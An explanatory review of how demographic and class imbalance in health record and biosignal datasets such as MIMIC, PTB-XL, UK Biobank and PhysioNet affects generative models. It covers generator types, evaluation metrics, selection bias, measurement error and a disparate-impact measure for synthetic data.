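# Demographic and class imbalance in health records and biosignal datasets, and its effect on generative models

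## Health records, body signals and the models that learn to generate them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient, including diagnoses, tests, treatments and personal details. A biosignal is a recording of the body's activity over time. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's, and a photoplethysmogram (PPG) uses light to track the pulse. Researchers collect health records and biosignals into large datasets and train models on them. Some are generative models, which learn the distribution of a dataset and can then produce new records that belong to no real patient.

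Health record and biosignal datasets hold many records of some kinds of patient and few of others. A generative model has less to learn from when a group has few records, so the records it generates for that group tend to be less accurate. Any predictor or forecast built on them can be less accurate as a result. How much harm this does depends a good deal on the dataset, the model and how the generated records are used.

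### What the data look like

Much of the research uses data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (Nafis, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 papers on synthetic health data and found that the most popular datasets were two versions of MIMIC, a public collection from that hospital. MIMIC-IV covers 431,231 hospital admissions and 73,181 intensive care stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Its tables list each patient's age and administrative gender, movements between wards, drug orders, laboratory results, bedside measurements and up to 39 billed diagnoses per admission.

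One of the plotted hospital stays begins with a cardiac arrest. The patient goes to intensive care and then to a general ward, has an operation, returns to intensive care as planned and finally goes home. Vital signs were recorded frequently only in intensive care, and the temperature readings cluster at the start, when staff were controlling the patient's temperature. The record therefore reflects what the hospital did as well as how the patient fared.

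Before training, researchers must choose a format for the data. One option is a flat table with a row per patient. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, a tutorial that uses MIMIC-IV, keeps age, sex, race, diagnoses and the latest body mass index and blood pressure. The other option is a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In the format that Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) use in *CEHR-XGPT*, the record of a 62-year-old woman who sees a doctor about high blood pressure and enters hospital ten days later would become something like: start year, age 62, female, race, visit begins, outpatient, hypertension, visit ends, ten-day gap, visit begins, inpatient, and so on.

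A biosignal recording is simpler to describe than a health record, but much denser. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a German collection of 21,837 ECG recordings from 18,885 patients. Each recording lasts ten seconds and has 12 leads, or electrical views of the heart, each sampled 500 times a second. An entry for a 62-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, therefore consists of his age, sex, a few coded statements and 60,000 voltages. A PPG has a single repeating wave, but a generator still has to get its details right. *VAMP-Diff* (2026) lists the steep rise as the heart contracts, the small notch on the way down and the variation from one beat to the next.

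### How the generators work

The earliest generators of patient records used hand-written rules or simple statistics. Deep learning arrived with medGAN in 2017. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) describes a growing shift since then towards models that treat a record as a sequence of tokens. The older methods are still in use.

A Bayesian network is a graph of arrows between attributes, with no loops. Each attribute has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the attributes whose arrows point to it, so the probability of a whole record is a product: $P(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$. To generate a patient record, the program might draw age and sex first, then high blood pressure given age, then kidney disease given age and blood pressure. The maximum number of parents per attribute limits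 how complicated a pattern the network can express. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of this type, PrivBayes, alongside two related models, MST, whose graph is a tree, and AIM, whose links have no direction. All three add random noise to their measurements of the data to protect privacy.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a probability distribution over a small set of hidden variables, and the decoder rebuilds the record from a random sample of that distribution. As *Trans-cVAE-GAN* explains for EEG signals, training penalises both the error in the rebuilt signal and the distance between the encoder's distribution and a simple reference distribution, typically a bell curve. The second penalty makes it possible, after training, to discard the encoder,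 draw hidden variables from the reference distribution and decode them into synthetic patient records.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also come in pairs, but the two networks compete. One turns random noise into fake records, while the other, the discriminator, tries to tell fake from real. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, use a common variant in which the discriminator $D$ gives each record a score and the generating network $G$ tries to close the gap in average score between real records $x$ and fakes made from noise $z$:

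$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(z))].$$

*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) describes a model for intensive care signals in which the discriminator judges every time step of a sequence. The generator and discriminator also receive a chosen attribute as part of their input at each step. This is called conditional generation, and it lets a user request records for a given diagnosis or sex. Other families of generative models can also do this.

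Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes a real record $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step $t$ grows. A neural network learns to estimate the noise from this mixture. To generate a new record, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps. *SynEHR* (2026) gives TabDDPM for general tables and ScoEHR for patient records as examples, and *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (2026) lists diffusion work on ECG and EEG.

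The last family of models generates data by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an intensive care model, reads a stay as tokens from a vocabulary of 4,986. It estimates the probability of every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the record and repeats. Numerical results enter as deciles, so a blood test result becomes "this test, third decile". Autoregressive ECG generators, which *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* lists among current methods, extend a waveform piece by piece in the same way. The choice of vocabulary already affects how rare patients are represented. TWICE replaces most codes that occur in fewer than 0.5% of training patients with a broader parent code or a catch-all token, and *Representation Before Training* (2026) points out that no later step can recover information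 lost in tokenisation.

### Three uses for a generator

Hospitals can release synthetic records when privacy rules prevent them from sharing real ones. Privacy was the most common purpose in the papers Nafis and colleagues reviewed, and they mention public programmes of this kind at the National Health Service in Britain and the US Department of Health and Human Services. A second use is augmentation, which means adding generated or altered records to real ones before training a predictor. *Large language models and synthetic health data* (Smolyak, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues, 2024) describes a GAN trained on data from 141,488 intensive care patients. Adding the time series it generated improved predictions of which patients would need a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure.

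To make a forecast, TWICE takes a real patient's record so far and samples 50 possible futures. If all 50 run long enough to show whether the patient is put on a ventilator within a day, and this happens in 10 of them, the predicted risk is 20%. This procedure predicted 19 intensive care outcomes as well as the best of 144 predictors that Lyu and colleagues trained for the purpose.

The three uses require different things of a generator. Synthetic data for release should keep the source's proportions, even for small groups, whereas augmentation often aims to change those proportions. They hardly matter for a forecast, which has to suit a particular patient. Pang and colleagues add that forecasting tolerates a compressed timeline, but realistic synthetic records need the full one, with its visits and gaps. *Medical world models* (2026) notes that "the recorded future is not purely biological",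 so a forecasting model predicts care as well as disease.

Most of the papers that Nafis and colleagues reviewed judge whether synthetic data can stand in for real data by comparing the statistics of the two. Another check, which Hyland and colleagues named "train on synthetic, test on real", measures how useful the synthetic data are for a prediction task. Researchers set some real patients aside, train the generator on the rest and use it to produce a labelled synthetic dataset. They then train a predictor on that dataset alone and score it on the real patients they set aside. The natural baseline is the same predictor trained on real records. Researchers can also train the predictor on real data and test it on synthetic data, but a generator that leaves out whole kinds of patient can still pass this reverse check, because the few kinds it does produce may be realistic.

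Even the forward check can mask large errors within groups when its result is averaged over everyone. Kuo and colleagues simulated 50,000 adults, generated synthetic copies and trained predictors of heart disease risk on them. They measured how far the slope of observed against predicted risk departed from the ideal value of 1. For their GAN, the departure was 0.048 overall, slightly better than the 0.065 from real training data. Within the five levels of social disadvantage, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, against 0.04 to 0.08 for real data. Each level held at least about 8,000 people, so small group size is unlikely to explain these errors, though it can cause further problems in datasets with smaller groups.

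### Imbalance, and a running example

Class imbalance means that some of the outcomes or diagnoses to be learned are much more common in a dataset than others. Demographic imbalance means that the dataset includes many more people from some groups than others, such as groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. A dataset can have one without the other. The ECG dataset PTB-XL is nearly balanced by sex, at 52% male and 48% female, but it has 9,528 normal recordings and only 16 of third-degree atrioventricular block, in which no electrical signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart.

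Problems are concentrated where demographic and class imbalance overlap. A cell is one combination of group and class, such as Black patients with atrial fibrillation, and its share of the dataset is roughly the group's share multiplied by the class's share. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) examined a MIMIC-III cohort of 18,094 patients, of whom 71.0% were White and 8.2% were Black. A sepsis cohort from MIMIC-IV in *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) was 68.8% White and 10.8% Black.

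In an imaginary dataset of 10,000 patients with a similar make-up, 7,100 are White, 800 are Black and 2,100 belong to other groups. Some condition occurs in 5% of each group.

| Group | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7,100 | 355 | 6,745 |
| Black | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Other | 2,100 | 105 | 1,995 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

Although the condition is equally common in every group, a model is trained on nearly nine White cases for each Black one. If researchers hold back a fifth of the data for testing, the test set contains about eight Black cases, and missing one changes the detection rate for Black patients by 12.5 percentage points.

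If 500 of 10,000 patients have a condition, a model that never predicts it is 95% accurate but finds none of them. Computing accuracy for each group doesn't reveal the problem if the condition is equally common in every group, because each result is also 95%. Real models come close to this. Röösli and colleagues re-ran a well-known model that predicts death in hospital and measured an accuracy of 89.6%, but it identified only 25.5% of the deaths. Always predicting survival would have been 88.4% accurate, because about 11.6% of the test cases ended in death.

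AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a better measure for this purpose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it using pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. AUROC is the proportion of these pairs in which the model gives the patient with the condition the higher risk, with ties counting half. The model that never predicts the condition gives everyone the same risk and scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while a perfect ranking scores 1. TWICE's average of 0.836 means it ranked about five in six pairs correctly.

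Per-group scoring uses only pairs in which both patients belong to the same group. The example has 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairs overall, and only 40 × 760 = 30,400 of them (0.6%) consist of two Black patients. A model could rank Black patients against each other no better than chance, and the overall AUROC might barely change. *SubROC* (2025) observes that the size of the change also depends on where the group's members fall in the ranking of everyone else.

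The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which some researchers prefer for rare conditions because it focuses on the cases a model flags, is a poor choice for comparing groups. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that AUPRC favours groups in which the condition is more common, provided the difference in frequency is large enough. AUROC uses only the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, so a model can rank Black patients well and still underestimate the risk for all of them.

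### Generalisation

A generator trained on the imaginary dataset has to generalise to rare patients in its source population, such as Black patients with the condition, of whom its training data include at most 40. Researchers can test this on held-out patients from the same hospital, which Van Calster and colleagues call internal validation, if they score each group separately.

People will also want to use the generator, or predictors trained on its output, in other hospitals and countries and with other devices. Checking whether they work there requires external validation, which means testing them on patients from a different place, period or setting. Differences between devices matter most for biosignals. Hospitals record ECGs with 12 leads, while many wearables have one, and *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine* describes attempts to generate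 all 12 from the few available.

The usual scores can also be misleading when a model is used at a different hospital. When Röösli and colleagues tested the Boston death predictor on Stanford patients, the share of deaths it caught fell from 25.5% to 18.6%. Accuracy rose slightly, to 90.7%, because a smaller share of the Stanford patients died.

Patients who are rare in a generative model's training data may be common at the hospital where the model is used. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, compared intensive care patients at three US health systems and found that 7% were African American in the Boston data, 12% at Northwestern Medicine and 55% at the University of Chicago. If a model trained on the Boston data reproduced Black patients poorly, the error would affect a small share of patients in Boston but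 more than half of those in Chicago.

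## How the datasets become skewed

In the Boston hospital's data, Black patients make up a smaller share of admissions than of emergency visits, and a smaller share still of intensive care patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined 336,824 visits by Black and White patients to the emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Black patients made 27.4% of these visits. Doctors admitted 35.9% of the Black visitors and 50.9% of the White ones, so the Black share of admissions was 21.1%. In the MIMIC-IV sepsis cohort mentioned earlier, Black patients make up 13.6% of the Black and White patients combined. In MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care in earlier years, the figure is 9.7%. The comparison is rough because the emergency figures count visits, and one person can visit many times.

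Most of the gap in admissions is associated with differences in age, symptoms and severity. The median age was 55 for White visitors and 46 for Black visitors, and triage nurses rated White visitors' cases as slightly more urgent on average. When Chang and colleagues paired Black and White visits with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 2.7. Triage scores might be biased, so they repeated the matching without the scores and got similar results. A group can therefore make up a smaller share of a hospital dataset than of the people who came in for care, even if staff treat similar patients alike.

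People who never came to the emergency department are missing from all of these counts. Hospital data alone can't show how many there are.

### Tests, diagnoses and deaths

Staff don't test every group equally often. In the matched Boston visits, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. White patients were also slightly more likely to have a full blood count (63.0% against 61.3%). But Black patients were more likely (19.3% against 17.2%) to be tested for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. Chang and colleagues found much the same pattern in Michigan.

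These small differences affect the labels that models learn from. Researchers often define an outcome such as a serious infection by a test result and count everyone without a test as negative. Suppose infection is equally common among patients in each group who have a blood culture. The data would then show about 8% fewer infections per visit for Black patients, because 9.5 is about 8% less than 10.3. A model would learn that Black patients have a lower risk. Chang and colleagues could not measure how much this harms real models, because nobody knows the true diagnosis of a patient without a test.

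Death records have a similar gap. Johnson and colleagues linked MIMIC-IV to the Massachusetts state registry to find deaths outside the hospital, and a blank date of death means the patient survived at least a year after last leaving hospital. Someone who went home to another state and died there could be counted as a survivor. Diagnoses come from billing codes, which trained coders choose after reading the signed notes. The coders have little reason to rank the codes by importance, so their order is a poor guide to which condition was most serious.

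### Which hospitals share their records

Researchers rely so heavily on the Boston hospital because it shares its data. *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the racial make-up of the hospital's MIMIC-III database as percentages. The last column below shows the number of patients these percentages represent, based on the paper's total of 38,623.

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
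| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 71.23% | 27,500 |
| Black | 7.64% | 2,950 |
| Asian | 2.37% | 920 |
| Other | 3.53% | 1,360 |
| Unknown | 15.22% | 5,880 |

In MIMIC-III, the unknown group is twice as large as the Black group and more than six times as large as the Asian group. If one in ten of the unknown patients were Asian, the true number of Asian patients would be about 1,500 rather than the recorded 920. A generator that correctly reproduces the dataset's Asian share therefore matches only the recorded share, which may be far from the true one.

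Groups defined by both ethnicity and outcome are even smaller. According to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, 11.5% of adult patients died in hospital. At that rate, about 105 of the Asian patients would have died, and a test set containing one fifth of the data would include about 21 of those deaths.

MIMIC-IV is larger and newer than MIMIC-III, but it comes from the same hospital. Burkhart and colleagues' figure of 7% for African Americans in Boston intensive care is close to the MIMIC-III share. Women account for 52.2% of hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV but 44.2% of intensive care stays. A team that wants the detailed bedside measurements has to use the intensive care part, where patients are older and a smaller share are women. Early users were limited to this part because, when *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*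 was in preparation, the public release covered only 50,048 intensive care patients out of 383,220 who had been in intensive care or the emergency department.

Johnson and colleagues list the main alternatives:

| Dataset | Source | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 200,859 stays |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | one Dutch academic hospital | 20,109 patients |
| HiRID | Bern University Hospital, Switzerland | almost 34,000 admissions |
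| PIC | a children's hospital at Zhejiang University, China | 12,881 patients |

Only eICU draws on many hospitals. PIC partly fills a gap in MIMIC-IV, which leaves out anyone who was under 18 at their first visit.

Many other datasets come with too little demographic information for outsiders to tell who is in them. *Diversity and inclusion within datasets in heart failure* (Laws, Charalambides and colleagues, 2025) searched ten years of articles on AI for heart failure and identified 72 datasets from 23 countries, with over two million people. Most datasets reported age (86%) and sex or gender (85%), but only 21 reported race or ethnicity, and eight reported socioeconomic status. In the 21 that reported race or ethnicity, 89% of the people were White. The other 51 could be more or less diverse, so this figure can't be generalized to heart failure data as a whole.

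Ranganathan and Bhopal (2006), in *Exclusion and Inclusion of Nonwhite Ethnic Minority Groups*, reviewed 72 long-running studies of heart disease in Europe and North America and found no description of ethnic make-up in 39 of them. Several studies had recruited in small towns or at workplaces, which determined much of their make-up before anyone was invited.

### What research teams leave out

Research teams then filter the shared data to suit their question. *Finding the best trade-off between performance and interpretability*, which predicts how long patients stay in hospital, started with the 58,976 admissions in MIMIC-III and excluded children, stays of less than a day and patients who died in hospital, leaving 30,764 stays. These exclusions are sensible for predicting length of stay, but a generator trained on the same cohort would have no examples of patients dying in hospital.

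A model that forecasts a patient's next admission must be trained on patients with at least two admissions. *Patient trajectory prediction in the Mimic-III dataset, challenges and pitfalls* reports that 38,983 of the 46,520 patients in the database (84%) have only one, so they are all excluded. The number of different diagnosis codes falls from 6,984 to 4,893, so some conditions no longer appear in the training data. The remaining patients survived one stay and returned to the same hospital, and they presumably have more chronic illness than those excluded.

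How skewed a dataset is depends as much on the choice of outcome as on the choice of patients. In MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of intensive care stays end in death in hospital, but 38.6% are followed by death within a year. Among all hospital admissions, the figures are 2.1% and 24.6%. "Mortality" in one dataset can therefore be a very rare class or a fairly common one, and papers are not always clear about which they mean. Salarian and colleagues give an in-hospital mortality of 40.57% for MIMIC-III, far above the 11.5% in the database's own paper, probably because their figure includes deaths after discharge.

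### Who volunteers

Cohort studies such as UK Biobank recruit people directly, so they can include people who rarely see a doctor. Researchers can also compare those who took part with those who didn't. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that UK Biobank wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.45% took part. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived, and it was three times as high among people over 60 as among those in their early forties.

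White people make up 94.6% of UK Biobank participants, but how far this is from the population's make-up depends on the comparison. Fry and colleagues compared it with people of the same ages in the national census, of whom 94.5% were White in 2001 and 91.3% in 2011. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) restricted the 2011 census to the mostly urban areas where people had received invitations, and found that the White share was 88.8%. The gap in this fairer comparison is almost six percentage points.

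Some groups are almost absent from a dataset. Of the 499,877 UK Biobank participants with a recorded ethnicity, 236 (about 0.05%) are Bangladeshi, compared with 0.3% in the 2011 census. If a condition occurred in 5% of them, the dataset would contain about 12 Bangladeshi cases.

Volunteers are also healthier than the general population, so diseases are rarer in the data. Among men aged 45 to 54, 4.6% of participants reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9% in a national survey. Among participants in their early seventies, the death rate was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women.

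Researchers disagree about whether this skew matters. Fry and colleagues argue that a study need not be representative to show how an exposure, such as smoking, relates to a disease. But van Alten and colleagues tested relationships between pairs of variables in UK Biobank and found that some had the wrong sign. People born before 1950 were more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely to in UK Biobank, because the older volunteers were unusually fit. Fry and colleagues' argument is even weaker for generative models, which learn the whole distribution. A model that reproduced UK Biobank perfectly would generate records in which older people report slightly better health than middle-aged people.

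van Alten and colleagues also estimated each participant's chance of taking part and gave more weight to people of the kinds who rarely did. This removed 87% of the bias on average in relationships between yes-or-no variables. The price is precision: the weighted data carry as much information as a representative sample about a third of the size (32%).

### Who is in biosignal datasets

PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes MIMIC, is also one of the largest sources of biosignals. For *Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets*, Jiang, Ashar and colleagues (2024) examined all 175 PhysioNet datasets that involved people. Where PhysioNet gave no demographic details, they looked in the original publications.

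| Reported by the dataset | Number of 175 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex or gender | 142 | 81.1% |
| Age | 139 | 79.4% |
| Race | 23 | 13.1% |
| Ethnicity | 14 | 8.0% |
| All four | 12 | 6.9% |
| None | 25 | 14.3% |

Smaller datasets often draw on larger ones, so they lack any details the larger ones omit, such as race. Only 17 of the 89 datasets from the United States included race, so local custom doesn't explain the omissions well.

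PhysioNet's datasets of the heart's electrical activity had on average 24% more men than women. The gap was 7% in critical care and 2% in studies of movement. Jiang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by sex, so the 24% gap is weak evidence about heart recordings in general. Still, apart from studies of pregnancy, no type of signal had more women than men.

North America supplied 52% of the datasets and Europe 32%. None came from Africa.

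Age and illness are confounded in the datasets. The average age of participants clusters around two peaks, one at 24 to 36 and a smaller one at 60 to 70. Of the 43 datasets in the younger peak, 26 covered healthy people and athletes. Of the 23 in the older peak, 12 covered conditions such as heart failure and Parkinson's disease, or patients in hospital care. Jiang and colleagues found only two datasets of healthy older people. A generator trained on the pooled recordings would therefore have little data for separating the effects of age on an older person's signal from the effects of disease.

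Camera-based pulse datasets are much smaller. The technique, remote photoplethysmography, detects the pulse from slight colour changes in a video of the face. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) reviewed 100 studies that used public datasets. The most popular dataset, UBFC-rPPG, appeared in 26% of the studies and has 42 people, 31 of them men. PURE appeared in 17% and has ten people, eight of them men. Both consist mainly of White participants. Fewer than 5% of the studies used BP4D+, which has 140 people, including Hispanic, Black and Asian participants. A larger and more diverse dataset was therefore already available, though researchers may sometimes have had reasons other than habit for not using it, such as access or recording conditions.

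In the typical dataset, about 45% of participants were White and under 25% were Black or Latino. These figures are uncertain. Most datasets don't record skin tone, so Bondarenko and colleagues inferred it from ethnic labels using rules they call imprecise, and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.05). To check the grouping, two of them rated skin tones in video frames and agreed closely, but the frames came from PURE, which has ten participants, most of them White. Men don't always outnumber women in these datasets; UBFC-Phys has 46 women and ten men.

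Less is known about EEG datasets. Jiang and colleagues found only nine datasets of brain and nerve signals on PhysioNet. Open EEG archives elsewhere contain mostly healthy young adults, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and few people over 50. This is almost the reverse of an intensive care dataset, and it gives a generator few examples from older people, in whom dementia and stroke are common.

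### Many recordings from few people

The number of recordings is often a poor guide to the number of people.

| Dataset | Recordings | People | Recordings per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PURE (face video) | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| VIPL-HR (face video) | 2,378 | 107 | 22 |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia (ECG) | 48 | 47 | 1 |
| PTB-XL (ECG) | 21,837 | 18,885 | 1.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, training part (ECG) | 558,464 | 112,902 | 4.9 |
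| Montreal Heart Institute (ECG) | 1,453,937 | 263,143 | 5.5 |

The last two rows come from *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026). Each MIT-BIH recording lasts half an hour. Researchers usually cut such recordings into short segments, and ten-second segments would produce 8,640 training examples from only 47 people.

Segments from one person resemble each other, so each new one adds less than a segment from someone new. Survey statistics has a standard formula for this. With $n$ people, $m$ segments each and a correlation of $\rho$ between segments from the same person, the effective number of independent segments is

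$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

PURE has two women with six one-minute videos each, which yield 72 ten-second clips. If the correlation $\rho$ between clips of the same woman is 0.5, the 72 clips carry about as much information as four independent clips. Cutting the videos more finely barely helps, because the effective number of clips can't exceed $n/\rho$, where $n$ is the number of women, and here that limit is four. A generator could learn to produce endless varied clips of these two women while learning almost nothing about women in general.

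Segments can also inflate test results. If clips of the same woman appear in both the training and test data, a model can do well by recognising her. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues avoided this by assigning each patient to only one of the two sets. In PURE, doing this would leave one woman for training and one for testing.

The Montreal data used by Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues come from over a quarter of a million people, so repetition is a much smaller worry. However, the hospital specialises in heart disease, which makes its patients unusual in another way. The researchers tested their models on 11 datasets but checked fairness only for age and sex.

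### The long tail of diagnoses

Even a demographically balanced dataset would have few records of most diseases, because most diseases are rare and hospitals use detailed codes. MIMIC-III has 8,929 diagnosis and procedure codes. According to *TransICD* (2021), 87.5% of them appear in fewer than 100 discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves. Only 1.84% of the diagnosis codes, about 127, appear in more than 1,000. *A Two-Stage Decoder for Efficient ICD Coding* (2023) reports that 5,394 codes, about 60% of the total, occur between one and ten times.

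When a diagnosis code appears in only ten records, smaller demographic groups will have few or no patients with it. For example, if the condition is equally common in every group, a dataset that is 7.64% Black will have, on average, less than one Black patient with that code.

More data does not necessarily reduce the number of rare classes. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023) describes a dataset of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with more than twice as many examples as MIMIC-III. It uses ICD-10, a newer and finer coding system, and half of the codes in the dataset appear in three summaries or fewer. Some codes appear only in the test data, so a model has to predict them without any training examples. The extra records mostly add to common conditions, while the finer system divides rare conditions among codes with even fewer examples each.

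Researchers often drop rare codes. A standard version of MIMIC-III keeps only the 50 most frequent codes, which reduces the 52,726 sets of discharge summaries to 11,368. Others merge codes, as TWICE does with most of its rare ones. One scheme maps 15,072 ICD-9 codes to 285 broader categories, which gives each category more records but no longer identifies specific rare diseases.

Heart rhythms have the same kind of tail. These are some of the counts in PTB-XL from Wagner and colleagues:

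| Rhythm | Recordings |
| --- | --- |
| Normal (sinus) rhythm | 16,782 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,514 |
| Fast sinus rhythm | 826 |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 637 |
| Working pacemaker | 296 |
| Atrial flutter | 73 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 27 |

There are 11 recordings of normal rhythm for every recording of atrial fibrillation and 230 for every recording of atrial flutter, a related disorder with a more regular pattern.

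Broad categories hide this imbalance. *ECG-image-database* gives counts for the current version of PTB-XL, which has 21,799 recordings in five main classes. The largest class, normal ECGs, has 9,514 recordings, and the smallest, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), has 2,649, a ratio of less than four to one. The 4,898 recordings of conduction disturbances include just 14 cases of second-degree block and the 16 cases of third-degree block mentioned earlier. PTB-XL's suggested split reserves one of ten equal parts for testing, so a test set would contain one or two cases of each. A generator could do well on all five main classes without ever producing a believable third-degree block.

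PTB-XL records sex, so anyone can count the women with atrial flutter. It has no column for race or ethnicity, so researchers cannot use it to count atrial fibrillation cases by ethnicity, which the National Physical Laboratory in Britain has done with other data.

### When the records themselves are wrong

All the gaps in numbers described so far could in principle close if someone collected more records. Errors in the records are another matter. Suppose that each recorded value for a group equals the true value plus a constant error $b$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a model estimates the group's average from $n$ independent records, its expected squared error is

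$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding records shrinks the second term but does not change the first. With a constant error of 2 and a noise variance of 16, the total is 5.6 with ten records, 4.16 with a hundred and 4.0016 with ten thousand, so the model's estimate converges on a value that is off by 2.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The remedy has to start with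 a better measure of need, because adding Black patients to the training data would only add more costs that understate their illness.

Pulse oximeters cause a similar problem at the bedside. They shine red and infrared light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, and estimate blood oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs, but skin pigment absorbs light too. *Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets* (Penmetcha, Rambabu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading almost three times as often as White patients. It also notes that skin tone and obesity together can change the strength of a wearable's pulse signal by up to 61%.

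A generator trained on oximeter readings will copy their measurement error. Comparing the synthetic data with the real data won't reveal the error, because the real readings contain it too. Finding it requires a more accurate measurement of the same patients. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units with the oxygen level in arterial blood taken at the same time. The study measured skin tone with a handheld spectrophotometer instead of guessing it from race. All five oximeters tested overestimated oxygen when it was low, which is when a false reading is most dangerous.

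Most hospital datasets record race but not skin tone, and race is a crude substitute. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* describes a newer dataset of acute care patients that includes skin tone, so researchers can look for this error directly.

Camera-based pulse measurement has both problems. Darker skin reflects less light back to the camera, and the datasets contain few people who have it. Bondarenko and colleagues cite an experiment that helps to separate the two effects. Traditional methods, which compute the pulse from colour changes with a fixed formula, had an average error of 5.2 beats per minute on people with lighter skin and 14.1 on people with the darkest skin. For deep learning models, the error rose from 6.0 to 9.5. The gap is larger for the traditional methods, which don't learn from a dataset, so much of it is probably due to the weaker signal. Bondarenko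 and colleagues take the results as a sign that imbalanced datasets cause gaps in accuracy, but more videos of dark-skinned people from the same cameras would probably remove only part of the gap.

Data cleaning and privacy rules can also damage the records of small groups. Wagner and colleagues found some implausible heights in PTB-XL, so they deleted the height of every patient whose calculated body mass index was above 40. Some of those patients must really have been severely obese, so this removed correct heights too. The team also set the age of everyone aged 90 or over to 300 to comply with US privacy standards. Unless researchers recode that column before training, a generative model will treat 300 as a real age.

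## Why a generator copies small groups less accurately

Suppose a hospital's records are all correct and the only question is how well a generator copies them. It can still copy one group better than another. Andrey and colleagues call this disparate impact, and they define it as a difference between two losses. Let $D$ be the real training data, $\tilde D$ the synthetic data made from them and $D'_k$ a set of held-out real people from group $k$. Let $f$ be whatever a user does with a dataset, such as training a predictor, and let $u$ be a score for the result. A generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups $k$ and $s$,

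$$\Big|\big[u(f(\tilde D),D'_k)-u(f(D),D'_k)\big]-\big[u(f(\tilde D),D'_s)-u(f(D),D'_s)\big]\Big|\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference the user will tolerate.

Suppose a predictor trained on real records has an AUROC of 0.86 for White patients and 0.83 for Black patients, and training it on synthetic records lowers these to 0.85 and 0.77. The losses are 0.01 and 0.06, so the disparate impact is 0.05. The original gap of 0.03 doesn't count, because the generator didn't cause it. Most earlier work on fairness in synthetic data treats the real data as biased and tries to generate fairer data. Andrey and colleagues take the real data as the target, so a perfect copy always passes their test, even if the real data include faulty oximeter readings.

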